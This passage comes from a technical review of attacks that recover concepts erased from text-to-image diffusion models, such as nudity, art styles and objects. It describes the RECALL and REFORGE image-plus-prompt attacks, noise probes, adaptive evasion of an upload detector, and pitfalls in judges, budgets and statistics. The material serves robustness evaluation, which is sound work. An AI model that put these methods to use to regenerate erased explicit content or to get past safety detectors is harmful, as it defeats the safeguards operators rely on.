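The risk in ordinary use depends more on how many starting latents lead to the erased concept than on whether one exists, because a random draw will practically never produce one particular latent, even a plausible one. Rusanovsky and colleagues partly address this by finding several distant latents that produce nearly the same picture. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) goes further by inverting a picture to a distribution covering all the latents that lead to it. It studies memorised training pictures, but the same idea could show whether erasure has shrunk the region of latents that leads to churches.

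### Probes that supply less of the picture

Another approach is to give the erased model partial information about the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* does this in several ways, for ten objects and three art styles. In *partial completion*, the base model performs the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps and the erased model performs the rest. After so few steps the latent is still very noisy, but it can already contain a rough layout. The paper also uses a noise probe, which adds no information about the concept. The erased model performs every step, with extra random noise added after each one, and the tester keeps the output that best matches the concept out of several runs. The noise lets the sampler leave the path it learned during erasure.

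The paper also covers two methods that aim at destruction. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at pictures of the concept. Task Vector first trains the model to get better at them and then changes the weights in the opposite direction. The figures are the shares of images in which a classifier found the concept, and the last column shows how often it found other concepts when the prompt asked for them, where higher is better:

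| Method | Plain prompts | Textual Inversion | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Noise probe | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
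| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

These probes distinguish between models. After 10 steps by the base model, UCE completes the concept in 62.1% of images and gradient ascent in 3.2%. The partly denoised latent therefore doesn't produce the concept without some contribution from the erased model, which UCE evidently can still make. STEREO's rise from 0.0% to 21.2% is harder to interpret, because the base model may have determined much of the image by the tenth step. After only 5 base-model steps, STEREO's rate is 3.2%.

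The noise probe gives the cleanest evidence because it doesn't show the model any part of the concept. ESD-u's rate of producing the concept rises from 1.0% with plain prompts to 27.7% with the probe, which is hard to explain unless the model can still draw it. Some of the increase comes from keeping the best of several runs, so a fair comparison would use the best of the same number of plain-prompt runs. Against Task Vector, the probe found the concept more often than Textual Inversion did (11.0% against 6.2%), even though the probe optimises nothing.

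*Inpainting* shows the opposite problem. The tester hides part of a picture of the concept and lets the erased model fill the gap. The classifier then found the concept in 63.8% of STEREO's results and 61.7% of those from gradient ascent, compared with 77.7% for the base model. But the classifier's input was the whole picture, including the part given to the model, so it could recognise a church from the half that was never hidden. A second measure scores how well the filled region alone matches the name of the concept. The base model scores 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7, and *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* describes the fillings by STEREO and gradient ascent as having little or no meaningful content.

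These two methods have low scores, but their models draw other concepts correctly only 52% to 53% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% for UCE, ESD and RECE. The models may have lost the erased concept in particular or become worse at finishing pictures of any kind. A tester could find out by giving them half-finished pictures of concepts that were not erased. If the gradient-ascent model completes pictures of dogs but not churches, the erasure has removed something specific to churches.

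## Attacks that combine a prompt with an image

Many image generators accept a picture along with the prompt, so that users can restyle a photograph or finish a sketch. In a combined attack, the prompt names the erased concept, and the picture supplies what the model no longer gets from the name, such as the layout, the colours and a rough outline. This should work against erasure methods that only cut the link from text to picture. Xiang and colleagues say these include some methods designed to withstand attacks. *VisualErase* (2026) concludes that robust erasure has to remove the paths by which a concept takes shape during denoising, because suppressing particular words leaves them intact.

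The image changes where denoising starts. With 50 steps and a noise strength of 0.6, image-to-image mode skips the first 20 steps, which would otherwise settle the layout, and runs the other 30 with the prompt. If the latent already holds the faint shape of a tower at that point, the model only has to turn that shape into a lighthouse.

The name can also weaken the attack by triggering the erasure, as Weng and colleagues saw with inverted latents on ESD and Receler. Combining the two inputs may therefore strengthen or weaken an attack, depending on the erasure method.

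### Optimising the picture, the prompt or both

Let $f(x,c)$ be the probability that picture $x$ and prompt $c$ together bring the concept back, and $c_0$ the original prompt. Then

$$\max_x f(x,c_0)\;\le\;\max_{x,\,c} f(x,c)$$

Some attackers keep the prompt fixed and search only for an image. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a white-box attack of this kind, called RECALL, and *REFORGE* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box one, also called REFORGE. Neither attack optimises both inputs, so their success rates are lower bounds for an attacker who can also change the prompt. The papers share an author, Renyang Liu, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

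*On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents MMP-Attack, which appends a few words to a prompt so that the model draws a different object from the one requested. It searches for words that bring the whole prompt's encoding close to the encodings of a reference picture and of a sentence naming the new object. Despite the paper's title, the attacker submits only text to the model. The targets were ordinary models, not unlearned ones.

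An experiment in the same paper helps explain why a picture might be useful to an attacker. The researchers filled 100 sentence templates with four subjects (cat, dog, bird and person) and compared the codes of the 400 prompts with those of the resulting pictures. Prompts from the same template often had similar codes whatever their subject, while the pictures' codes grouped by subject, so a picture's code indicates the subject more clearly than a prompt's does.

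### RECALL: fitting a picture to the erased model

RECALL, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, needs the erased weights, a prompt that names the concept and one reference picture of it. The attack starts from a mixture of 25% reference picture and 75% random noise and encodes it as a latent $z$. At each of 50 noise levels, it adds the same noise to $z$ and to the reference's latent $z^{\text{ref}}$, runs both through the erased denoiser with the same prompt, and adjusts $z$ to bring the two predictions together:

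$$\min_z\;\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

P4D also matches noise predictions, but it compares two models' predictions on one latent. RECALL doesn't need the base model because it compares predictions for two latents in the same model. (As printed, RECALL's update adds the gradient of this loss, which would drive the predictions apart. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's general formula has a minus sign.) After every fifth level, RECALL blends in another 5% of the reference latent. Finally, it decodes $z$ into an ordinary picture and gives the picture to the model with the unchanged prompt.

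The attack stops as soon as the concept reappears and fails if it hasn't reappeared after the 50th level. Liu and colleagues say the attack needs no external classifier. This is true of the loss, but a person or program must still recognise the concept in the output to decide when to stop.

They attacked ten erasure methods, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, Forget-Me-Not, SPM, AdvUnlearn, MACE, RECE, Receler, ConceptPrune, UCE and DoCo, which trains the model in competition with a second network. There were 50 prompts each for parachutes, churches and Van Gogh's style, and 142 for nudity. One reference picture served for all the prompts of a task. These are the average success rates over the ten models, with each prompt counted as one attempt:

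| Input | Parachute | Church | Van Gogh's style | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 19.0% | 26.4% | 59.6% | 24.3% |
| Reference picture alone | 83.2% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Prompt with a random image | 15.4% | 13.6% | 26.2% | 10.5% |
| Prompt with the reference, not optimised | 69.2% | 34.6% | 37.2% | 27.7% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk (text only) | 59.8% | 62.4% | 97.2% | 63.9% |
| RECALL | 97.0% | 73.4% | 97.4% | 80.8% |

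RECALL's averages range from 73.40% to 97.40%. It beats UnlearnDiffAtk by 16.90 percentage points for nudity, 0.20 for Van Gogh's style, 11.00 for churches and 37.20 for parachutes. Its average was lower, at 65.44%, on one of two further sets of nudity prompts.

The 0.20 points for Van Gogh's style are one picture out of 500. Both attacks were already close to the maximum, partly because an image counted as a success if Van Gogh was among the judge's top ten guesses, whereas Zhang and colleagues had allowed only the top three. The parachute result, however, could change a tester's mind. UnlearnDiffAtk failed on four prompts in ten, and on one of the models it succeeded on only 14%. RECALL succeeded on at least 88% on each of the ten models.

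On the ten models that had unlearned churches, RECALL's success rate ranges from 20% to 100%. UnlearnDiffAtk or Concept Inversion beat RECALL by 2 to 10 points on five of these models. Using the best attack for each model raises the average success rate from 73.4% to 76.2%. A test should therefore include text attacks as well as attacks that combine a prompt with an image.

RECALL was also faster on the nudity task, taking about 64 seconds on average, compared with 232 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 238 for P4D, excluding prompts that worked unaltered. Preparing the picture requires the model's weights, but anybody could then use it without them by uploading it to a website that runs the same erased model.

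Liu and colleagues also report that RECALL's images match the original prompt best, with an average score of 30.28, compared with 28.00 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 20.01 for Concept Inversion. The set-up explains part of this difference. In the examples they list, the prompt for Concept Inversion is only the learned word, so the model never received the rest of the description against which its images are scored.

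### REFORGE: preparing the picture without the target

REFORGE, published in March 2026, assumes an attacker who can send a picture and a prompt to the erased model but can't read its weights. He prepares the picture on a public surrogate. For every prompt, Zou and colleagues had another generator draw a reference picture, and they kept only the prompts whose picture showed the concept. REFORGE reduces the reference to something like a crude painting with a few flat colours, which keeps the composition and loses the detail. It then alters the painting so that its latent approaches that of the reference:

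$$\min_{z}\;\tfrac1n\lVert z^{\text{ref}}-z\rVert_2^2$$

Cross-attention maps from the surrogate show which parts of the picture match the concept's name, and the attack concentrates its changes there. The attacker uses the erased model only at the end, submitting the picture to it with the unmodified prompt. Zou and colleagues allow every method ten calls to the erased model.

The parachute test used 45 pairs of prompt and reference. The percentages are all multiples of 1/45, so the unit of attempt must be the pair and not the single call:

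| Erasure method | Plain prompt | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | REFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 15.55% | 0.00% | 44.44% | 26.66% | 93.33% |
| UCE | 6.66% | 4.44% | 13.33% | 20.00% | 71.11% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.44% | 0.00% | 6.66% | 2.22% | 57.77% |
| DoCo | 46.66% | 24.44% | 64.44% | 64.44% | 91.11% |
| MACE | 6.66% | 6.66% | 6.66% | 17.77% | 11.11% |
| ConceptPrune | 95.55% | 68.88% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 97.77% |
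| Average | 29.25% | 17.40% | 39.25% | 38.51% | 70.36% |

The AdvUnlearn results are the best argument in either paper for testing with images. Plain prompts produced a parachute in 2 of 45 cases, the best text attack in 3, and REFORGE in 26. Since AdvUnlearn doesn't change the denoiser, it makes sense that the model would still complete a partly drawn parachute.

MACE looks like the exception, though REFORGE's low score against it on parachutes reflects a weakness of REFORGE, or of the way it feeds in the picture, at least as much as any strength of MACE. REFORGE brought back parachutes for only five pairs (11.11%), fewer than Ring-A-Bell's eight. On nudity it scored 14.66%, below the plain prompt's 24.00%, and on Van Gogh's style it matched the plain prompt exactly. But Liu and colleagues also attacked MACE, as one of ten methods, and RECALL never fell below 88% on parachutes, so it must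 have reached at least that on MACE. Even the unoptimised reference picture with the prompt never fell below 32%. A developer who had run only REFORGE might therefore wrongly conclude that MACE withstands combined attacks.

SneakyPrompt scores lower on average than the unmodified prompt on all three tasks: 17.40% against 29.25% for parachutes, 32.88% against 47.66% for nudity, and 35.76% against 71.17% for Van Gogh's style. SneakyPrompt was built to get past filters, Zou and colleagues changed its objective for these tests, and ten calls give its reward-based search very little to learn from. Beating it in this form is therefore not evidence of REFORGE's strength.

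The comparison with the other baselines is fairer but incomplete, because Zou and colleagues ran only the text variants of MMA-Diffusion and didn't run DiffZOO or a language model that rewrites prompts. If we take the best text result on each erased model, including plain prompts, the text attacks average 42.2% on parachutes, 61.0% on nudity and 71.9% on Van Gogh's style. REFORGE leads by 28, 6 and 3 points respectively, so the image gives a large advantage on parachutes and a modest one on the other two tasks. Some of the models also left little of Van Gogh's style to recover, as UCE and ConceptPrune still produced it for every plain prompt.

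### Whether the picture carries the concept in

The main objection to both attacks is that the attacker gives the model an image of the concept it was supposed to unlearn. If someone uploads a picture of a parachute and gets a parachute back, the model may only have cleaned up the picture.

RECALL is open to this objection because a quarter of its starting image is the reference. If the gradient updates had no effect, blending would still raise the reference's share to about 55% by the end of the run, assuming the encoder is roughly linear. The updates are small, at most 0.02 per number in the latent at each noise level, and most of the successful runs end early. Raising the reference's share at the start also raised the success rate, until it levelled off at about 30%.

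Both losses are also smallest when the attack image is identical to the reference image. RECALL's two predictions match if $z=z^{\text{ref}}$, and REFORGE directly minimises the distance between the two latents. Optimisation without limit would therefore reproduce the reference. The first control should be to submit the unmodified reference with the prompt, which takes an attacker no effort.

Four controls, besides the prompt alone, would separate recovery from copying:

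| Control | What it isolates | In RECALL's paper | In REFORGE's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | How much of the upload passes straight through | Yes | No |
| Prompt with the picture, not optimised | What the optimisation adds | Yes | No |
| Prompt with an unrelated picture | Whether any picture, or repeated trying, would do | Nudity only, on ESD and UCE | No |
| The same attack on a model that never learned the concept | What the erased weights contributed | No | No |

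For parachutes, the first control confirms much of the objection. The picture alone scores 83.2%, so RECALL's 97.0% should be counted as a 14-point gain over copying rather than a 78-point gain over the plain prompt. Adding the prompt to the untouched picture lowers the rate to 69.2%, presumably because the name triggers the erasure. The picture alone scores between 84% and 96% on nine of the ten models, so its score depends mostly on the input and hardly on the model.

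The tenth model can be identified as ESD because the paper reports ESD's results separately elsewhere. On ESD, the prompt alone scores 4%, the picture alone 20%, and the two together 94% without any optimisation. If they worked independently, the combination would reach only 23%. The prompt and picture therefore reinforce each other on this model, but this doesn't show whether the parachute comes from the weights or the prompt merely helps the model keep what is in the picture.

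With churches, more of RECALL's success could come from recovering the unlearned concept. RECALL scores 73.4%, compared with 15.2% for the picture alone and 34.6% for the untouched prompt and picture together. But each task had only one reference picture, so the gap between the picture-alone scores for parachutes (83.2%) and churches (15.2%) may be due as much to the particular pictures as to the concepts. With Van Gogh's style, the picture alone never succeeded, so copying can't explain RECALL's 97.4%. UnlearnDiffAtk reaches 97.2% with text alone, though, so this task doesn't show that a picture is needed.

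RECALL's loss pulls the attack image toward the reference image, so it is puzzling that the attack beats the untouched reference. The noise in the attack image may give the prompt more influence. RECALL may also benefit from repeated attempts, since it can try up to 50 times and, judging by the description, the controls get one attempt. On the ESD church model, the prompt with the untouched reference scores 46% and RECALL scores 96%, but five independent attempts at 46% would already give 95%. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds (2026)* shows that repeated attempts can matter even without an image, because a prompt that appears safe in a first test may reproduce the erased concept from another random seed. The fair control is the untouched reference with as many attempts as the attack gets.

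The experiment with unrelated pictures partly answers this. On the nudity task, Liu and colleagues replaced the reference with a picture of a bird or of clothed people and otherwise ran RECALL as usual, with all its attempts. The success rate fell towards that of the prompt alone, and the few successes came late. So on this task repeated attempts achieved little by themselves, and not every picture works. But the result doesn't refute the copying objection, because a picture without the concept contains nothing of it to copy.

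A halfway case in the same experiment provides better evidence. RECALL did better on both ESD and UCE when the reference pictures showed people in swimwear than when they were unrelated. Unless the detector mistook swimwear for nudity, the model must have supplied something that the picture lacked. A tester could apply the same idea to a harmless concept, for example by combining a prompt for a lighthouse with a picture of a plain tower and having the judge look for the lamp room.

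Liu and colleagues offer two further arguments that RECALL doesn't just copy its reference picture. The attack still worked on churches with three other references from the Internet, scoring 92% to 96% on ESD and 66% to 72% on UCE. This shows that it doesn't depend on one lucky picture, but all three references showed a church, so the model could still have copied the church from them. RECALL's outputs were also more varied than those from the picture alone, but a model could keep the shape of an uploaded parachute and change the sky behind it. Measuring how far each output is from its reference would be more informative.

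REFORGE is harder to defend, because its reference image shows the very scene in the prompt, and Zou and colleagues ran none of the four controls. They tried several references per task and the success rate stayed high, but every reference contained the concept. RECALL's controls give some idea of what the missing ones might have shown. On parachutes, RECALL's untouched reference with the prompt scored 94% against ESD and 60% against UCE, while REFORGE's optimised attack scored 93.33% and 71.11%. The papers differ in their prompts, references and number of attempts, but an attacker who skipped REFORGE's optimisation and uploaded the unaltered reference would quite possibly do about as well.

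Only the last control in the table addresses the weights directly. A tester would give the same pictures and prompts to the erased model and to one that never learned churches, and subtract:

$$\text{recovery}=\text{ASR}_{\text{erased}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{never learned}}$$

If both models produce a church equally often, the attack doesn't depend on what a model learned about churches. As with inversion, the stand-in could be a small model trained without the concept or a concept that the base model can't draw.

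How much these controls matter depends on what the tester wants to know. An auditor checking whether the weights still contain a painter's style can't use a combined attack without them. A company that wants to keep its website from producing images of parachutes has to count every parachute, including the copied ones. But if its erased model only copies parachutes from users' uploads, changing the weights further may not help, while checking the uploads might.

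### Attacks designed around a defence that watches the picture

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no combined attack on erased models that is adaptive or that targets a defence that inspects the image input. RECALL and REFORGE are static, because each applies one procedure to every erasure method. Tae and colleagues cite a multimodal attack on safety filters, but a filter in front of a model is a different target from an erased model.

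Neither attack had to get past a check on the uploaded picture. The simplest check would run the judge on the upload and refuse it if the concept is visible. That would stop most untouched references, and perhaps many optimised ones, since both attacks move their picture towards a clear image of the concept. An attacker who knew about the check would look for a pair that works and also passes. With $D(x)$ for the detector's score on the upload and $\tau$ for the threshold at which the operator refuses it, he faces the problem

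$$\max_{x,\,c}\;f(x,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x)<\tau$$

The constraint can only lower the attacker's best success rate, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The swimwear references helped the attack without showing the erased concept, which suggests that some useful images would still satisfy the constraint. Testing under this constraint would also weaken the copying objection, because the operator's own detector would have classified the upload as free of the concept.

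An attacker would need to adapt differently to IRECE, which relies on the concept's name to find the region of the latent to overwrite. The attacker could look for wordings that make this region harder to find.

An attacker who knows that the defence reacts to an object's name can adapt without any optimisation, by keeping the picture and describing only the rest of the scene in the prompt. On nine of the ten parachute models in RECALL's paper, adding a prompt that named the parachute either lowered the picture's success rate or raised it by at most 14 points. On one model the rate fell from 88% with the picture alone to 32% with the prompt. Neither paper reports this adaptation, but a tester could run it with the same pictures and judge and a rewritten list of prompts.

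## Judges, budgets and sample sizes behind a success rate

To turn an attack's images into a success rate, the tester chooses a judge, the number of tries that make up one attempt, the number of prompts and a way to combine different attacks. These choices can affect the result more than the attack itself. For UnlearnDiffAtk against a model from which ESD had erased nudity, *VisualErase* reports a success rate of 76.1% with one judge and 5.6% with another.

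### Where the judge draws the line

NudeNet, the usual judge for nudity, gives a confidence score to each exposed body part it detects, and the tester sets the minimum score that counts. Zou and colleagues set it at 0.45, while *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.6 for two sets of adversarial prompts and 0.45 for a third, then averages the three rates. Lowering the threshold can only add successes, so rates measured at different thresholds aren't comparable.

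The choice of which body parts to count can matter even more. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) counts four classes on the I2P prompts, while *Beyond Text Prompts* counts nine, including feet, armpits and bellies. *ScaleErasure* (2026), which studies a generator that isn't a diffusion model, lists NudeNet's detections on I2P class by class. The base model has 1,042 detections, of which 711 are armpits, bellies or feet. UCE lowers the total over all nine classes by 38%, to 646, but the count for the other six classes rises from 331 to 358.

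For art styles, the tester decides how many of the classifier's top guesses count. Zou and colleagues accept only the first, while *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) accepts any of the first ten. For UnlearnDiffAtk attacks on models that had Van Gogh's style erased with ESD, *VisualErase* reports a 32% success rate with one guess, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 76% with three.

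### How often the judge is wrong

*VisualErase* introduces an erasure method of the same name, which trains a model to turn noised pictures of a concept into edited versions without it. Its researchers noticed that NudeNet often flagged images with nothing explicit in them, including armour, puppets, covered people and censor-like blur. They built a stricter judge, which puts two questions to a vision-language model and also uses NudeNet's score. These are the success rates of two attacks under both judges:

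| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet | UnlearnDiffAtk, stricter judge | TINA+, NudeNet | TINA+, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (base) | 100.0% | 39.8% | 100.0% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 76.1% | 5.6% | 86.4% | 39.0% |
| MACE | 81.7% | 7.7% | 93.2% | 43.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 44.9% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 0.0% |

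Changing the judge also changes the ranking. VisualErase resists UnlearnDiffAtk less well than AdvUnlearn and STEREO do under NudeNet, but it ties with STEREO for first place under the stricter judge. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 VisualErase cases, and the stricter judge confirmed none of them.

The people who built the defence also built the judge that favours it, so the judge's errors matter. They set its thresholds on 83 hand-labelled images, where it raised no false alarms but found only 15 of the 19 that showed recognisable nudity. It would probably do somewhat worse on images that weren't used to set the thresholds. NudeNet's 30.5% is clearly too high for VisualErase, but the stricter judge's 0% may be slightly too low.

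Farashah and colleagues found a similar gap on FLUX.1-dev. On one set of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the unerased model's images, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to rate image safety, flagged 11.50%. After they applied their own erasure method, the figures were 12.20% and 0.30%. Many of the images that NudeNet flagged after erasure showed clothed people. Farashah and colleagues reported LlavaGuard results only for the unerased model and their own method, so those results don't show how the rival method would have ranked.

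Judges of other concepts make similar mistakes. *VisualErase* reports a celebrity test in which the detector counted eight images from three attacks as successes, but the researchers could not recognise the celebrity in any of them. *VisualErase* also withholds its rates for tench, because the classifier often gave that label to other fish, fishing scenes and blurred objects. This casts some doubt on the high tench rates in other papers, which also come from automatic classifiers.

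A judge can also miss nudity that is present. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on three image sets and found an overall accuracy of 58% to 73%. Most of the errors were misses, with missed-detection ratios of 12% to 25% and false-detection ratios below 1%. The two findings are compatible, because a detector may miss details in ordinary pictures and still raise false alarms on the unusual images an erased model produces under attack.

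Some damaged images pass as successful erasures. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports that binary classifiers frequently label meaningless noise as safe. It proposes four labels instead of two, including one for images unrelated to the prompt. Farashah and colleagues found a related problem with erased celebrities. A picture without a face counts as a successful erasure, and the ESD models produced a detectable face in only 66% to 74% of their images.

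The effect of judge errors on a success rate follows from a short formula. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge detects, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The measured rate $q$ is then on average

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a detector flags 90% of images that contain a lighthouse ($s=90\%$) and 10% of those that don't ($f=10\%$). If the base model draws a lighthouse in 80% of images, the tester measures 74%, which is close to the true rate. If the erased model draws one in 2% of images, the tester measures 11.6%, mostly from false alarms. False alarms distort the measured rate more as erasure improves.

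A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ can solve for the true rate:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

But both numbers depend on the images, so the tester should estimate them on the erased model's outputs under the attack being tested. Few published error rates come from such images. For example, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that its vision-language judges are 76% to 85% accurate, but this was measured on labelled collections of cartoon characters and artworks.

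*JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for attacks on image generators, defines a human-verified success rate, which counts an image only if the automatic judge and a majority of five annotators both label it harmful. This removes the judge's false alarms but can't recover successes it missed. To estimate how many it missed, people also need to check a sample of the images the judge labeled harmless.

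### Attacks that can see the judge

The errors grow when the attacker uses the same judge during the search. Suppose an erased model can't draw lighthouses at all, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of its pictures. An attack that generates 100 pictures and stops at the first one flagged will report a success with probability

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%$$

if the errors are independent. The search has found the detector's mistakes and not a lighthouse. A gradient attack on the detector could find them faster.

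The remedy is a held-out judge, such as the one Komaei Koma and colleagues describe for BEAP. If this second detector also has a 2% false-alarm rate and makes unrelated mistakes, it will confirm only about 2% of the false successes. Two detectors trained on similar data will share some mistakes, so the protection is weaker in practice. Nobody seems to have measured this bias for erased models.

### What a larger budget buys

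If each query succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ queries is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p=5\%$, this gives 40% for ten queries and 99% for a hundred. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the same point about jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries to get an AI system to do something it should refuse. An input that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Comparing one attack's best of 392 attempts with another's single attempt therefore reveals little about which attack is better.

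Real queries aren't independent, and the main reason is that prompts differ. An average of 5% per query can arise in several ways, which lead to very different results at larger budgets:

| How the 5% arises | 1 query | 10 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Half the prompts work 10% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| One prompt in twenty always works, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

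Differences between prompts can only lower the result below the simple formula, but an attack that learns from feedback can exceed it because its later queries are more likely to succeed than its earlier ones. The result also depends on whether the attacker can change the random seed. Zou and colleagues allow ten calls but fix the seed, so resubmitting the same prompt and picture would return the same image. An attacker who can draw new seeds gets ten separate chances to succeed with the same prompt and picture.

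For these reasons, a tester can't work out the success rate at 100 queries from the rate at one. Plotting successes against the number of queries would let readers find the figure for their own attacker's budget.

The average number of queries depends on how the tester treats failures. Suppose an attack on 100 prompts has a budget of 100 queries each, breaks 80 of them after 15 queries on average, and fails on the other 20. The average over the successes is 15. If each failure counts as the full budget, the average rises to

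$$\frac{80\times 15+20\times 100}{100}=32$$

Averaging queries over successes alone makes an attack look more efficient if it gives up on hard prompts. Counting each failure as the full query budget corrects this, but the average then depends on the budget. If the budget were 200 queries and the same 20 prompts still failed, the average would be 52. Even that would underestimate the queries needed to break every prompt, because the failed prompts would each need more than 200, and how many more is unknown.

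### What 45 or 48 prompts can show

A success rate also varies with the choice of prompts. The *Wilson interval* estimates by how much. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ independent attempts, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z=1.96$, about 95% of intervals calculated in this way contain the true rate. Zou and colleagues give no intervals for REFORGE, but the counts are easy to recover from the percentages. These are three of their results against AdvUnlearn, with one plain-prompt result for comparison:

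| Test | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute, REFORGE | 26 of 45 | 57.77% | 43% to 71% |
| Parachute, best text attack | 3 of 45 | 6.66% | 2% to 18% |
| Van Gogh's style, REFORGE | 10 of 48 | 20.83% | 12% to 34% |
| Van Gogh's style, plain prompts | 7 of 48 | 14.58% | 7% to 27% |

On parachutes, chance can't plausibly explain REFORGE's lead over the text attacks. The exact rate is less certain, since the test can't distinguish a model that fails half the time from one that fails two times in three. On Van Gogh's style, the intervals for the two rates largely overlap, and the 95% interval for their difference runs from about −9 to +22 points, so the test doesn't show whether the picture helped the attacker at all.

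Overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference is unproven. Because both methods used the same prompts, a better comparison is a *paired test*, which counts only the prompts on which one method succeeded and the other failed. REFORGE had three more successes than the plain prompts. In the case most favourable to it, it broke every prompt that the plain text broke and three others. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as one-sided as 3 to 0 would still occur with probability $2\times(1/2)^3=25\%$, so even a paired test can't establish which is better.

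Pairing would have helped if the effect had been slightly larger. If REFORGE had broken 16 prompts and the plain text 10, their separate intervals would still have overlapped. But if those 16 included all 10, the prompts broken by only one method would split 6 to 0, and a split that uneven has only a 3% probability if the methods are equally effective. Others can run this test when researchers publish the result for each prompt, not just the total.

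Using several seeds per prompt adds less information than the number of images suggests. In a test with ten erased celebrities, Farashah and colleagues made 250 images from 50 Ring-A-Bell prompts with five seeds each. If a prompt that works with one seed tends to work with the others, those images aren't 250 independent attempts. With a correlation of $\rho$ between images from the same prompt, they are worth about

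$$\frac{250}{1+4\rho}$$

independent ones, which is 83 for $\rho=0.5$ and 50 for $\rho=1$. In the same experiment, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 4% of 50 images with their method and 6% with each of two rivals, a difference of a single image.

A success rate of 0% should also be reported with a confidence interval. *VisualErase* reports 0% for UnlearnDiffAtk against Van Gogh's style on 50 prompts, and the Wilson interval extends to 7%. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds on fewer than 1% of prompts, a tester would need about 300 independent prompts with no successes. All these intervals assume that the judge is right and that the prompts are a random sample of those the attacker would use.

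### Averages, maxima and unions

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same 100 prompts. One breaks 5 prompts and the other 20. The average success rate is 12.5%, and the best single attack reaches 20%. The share of prompts broken by at least one attack, called the *union*, lies between 20% and 25%, depending on how many prompts both attacks broke. With $B_i$ for the set of prompts broken by attack $i$, the general rule is

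$$\max_i |B_i|\;\le\;\Big|\bigcup_i B_i\Big|\;\le\;\sum_i |B_i|$$

The average is the expected success rate of an attack picked at random from the list. Few attackers choose that way, and anyone can lower the average by adding a useless attack. A third attack that breaks nothing would bring it down to 8.3% and leave the maximum and the union unchanged.

The maximum is the success rate of an attacker who uses one method throughout and knows which works best. *VisualErase* reports this figure for seven attacks. In the celebrity test, six of them never succeeded against STEREO, while TINA+ succeeded in 94% of cases. The maximum is therefore 94%, whereas the average of 13% would make STEREO look fairly safe.

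Choosing between the average and the highest rate can also change a ranking. Over three sets of adversarial prompts, Farashah and colleagues report the lowest average for their method, TEA, at 1.14%, compared with 1.18% for DES and 1.38% for AdvUnlearn. By the highest of the three rates, DES ranks first at 1.50%, followed by AdvUnlearn at 2.10% and TEA at 2.21%, though the differences are small by both measures.

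The highest of several noisy success rates tends to overstate the true rate. If seven attacks each had a true rate of 10% and the tester ran them on separate samples of 50 prompts, the highest measured rate would average about 16%. The tester can avoid this by using half of the prompts to choose the best attack and the other half to measure its success rate.

The union counts a prompt as a success if any attack works on it, so it describes an attacker who tries every attack on the list. Seven attacks with 100 queries each can use 700 queries per prompt, so their union isn't comparable with the success rate of one attack limited to 100. The union also requires every attack to start from the same prompts. *VisualErase* runs each attack on its own benchmark, so readers can compute an average or a maximum from its tables, but not a union.

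### The minimum a report should state

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the report states at least:

- the judge, its threshold, and the classes or number of guesses that count as a success;
- the unit of attempt, with the number of prompts and of images per prompt;
- the budget for each attempt, and how the average treats failures;
- the seeds, including whether the attacker may draw new ones;
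- the success rate of the same inputs on the base model.

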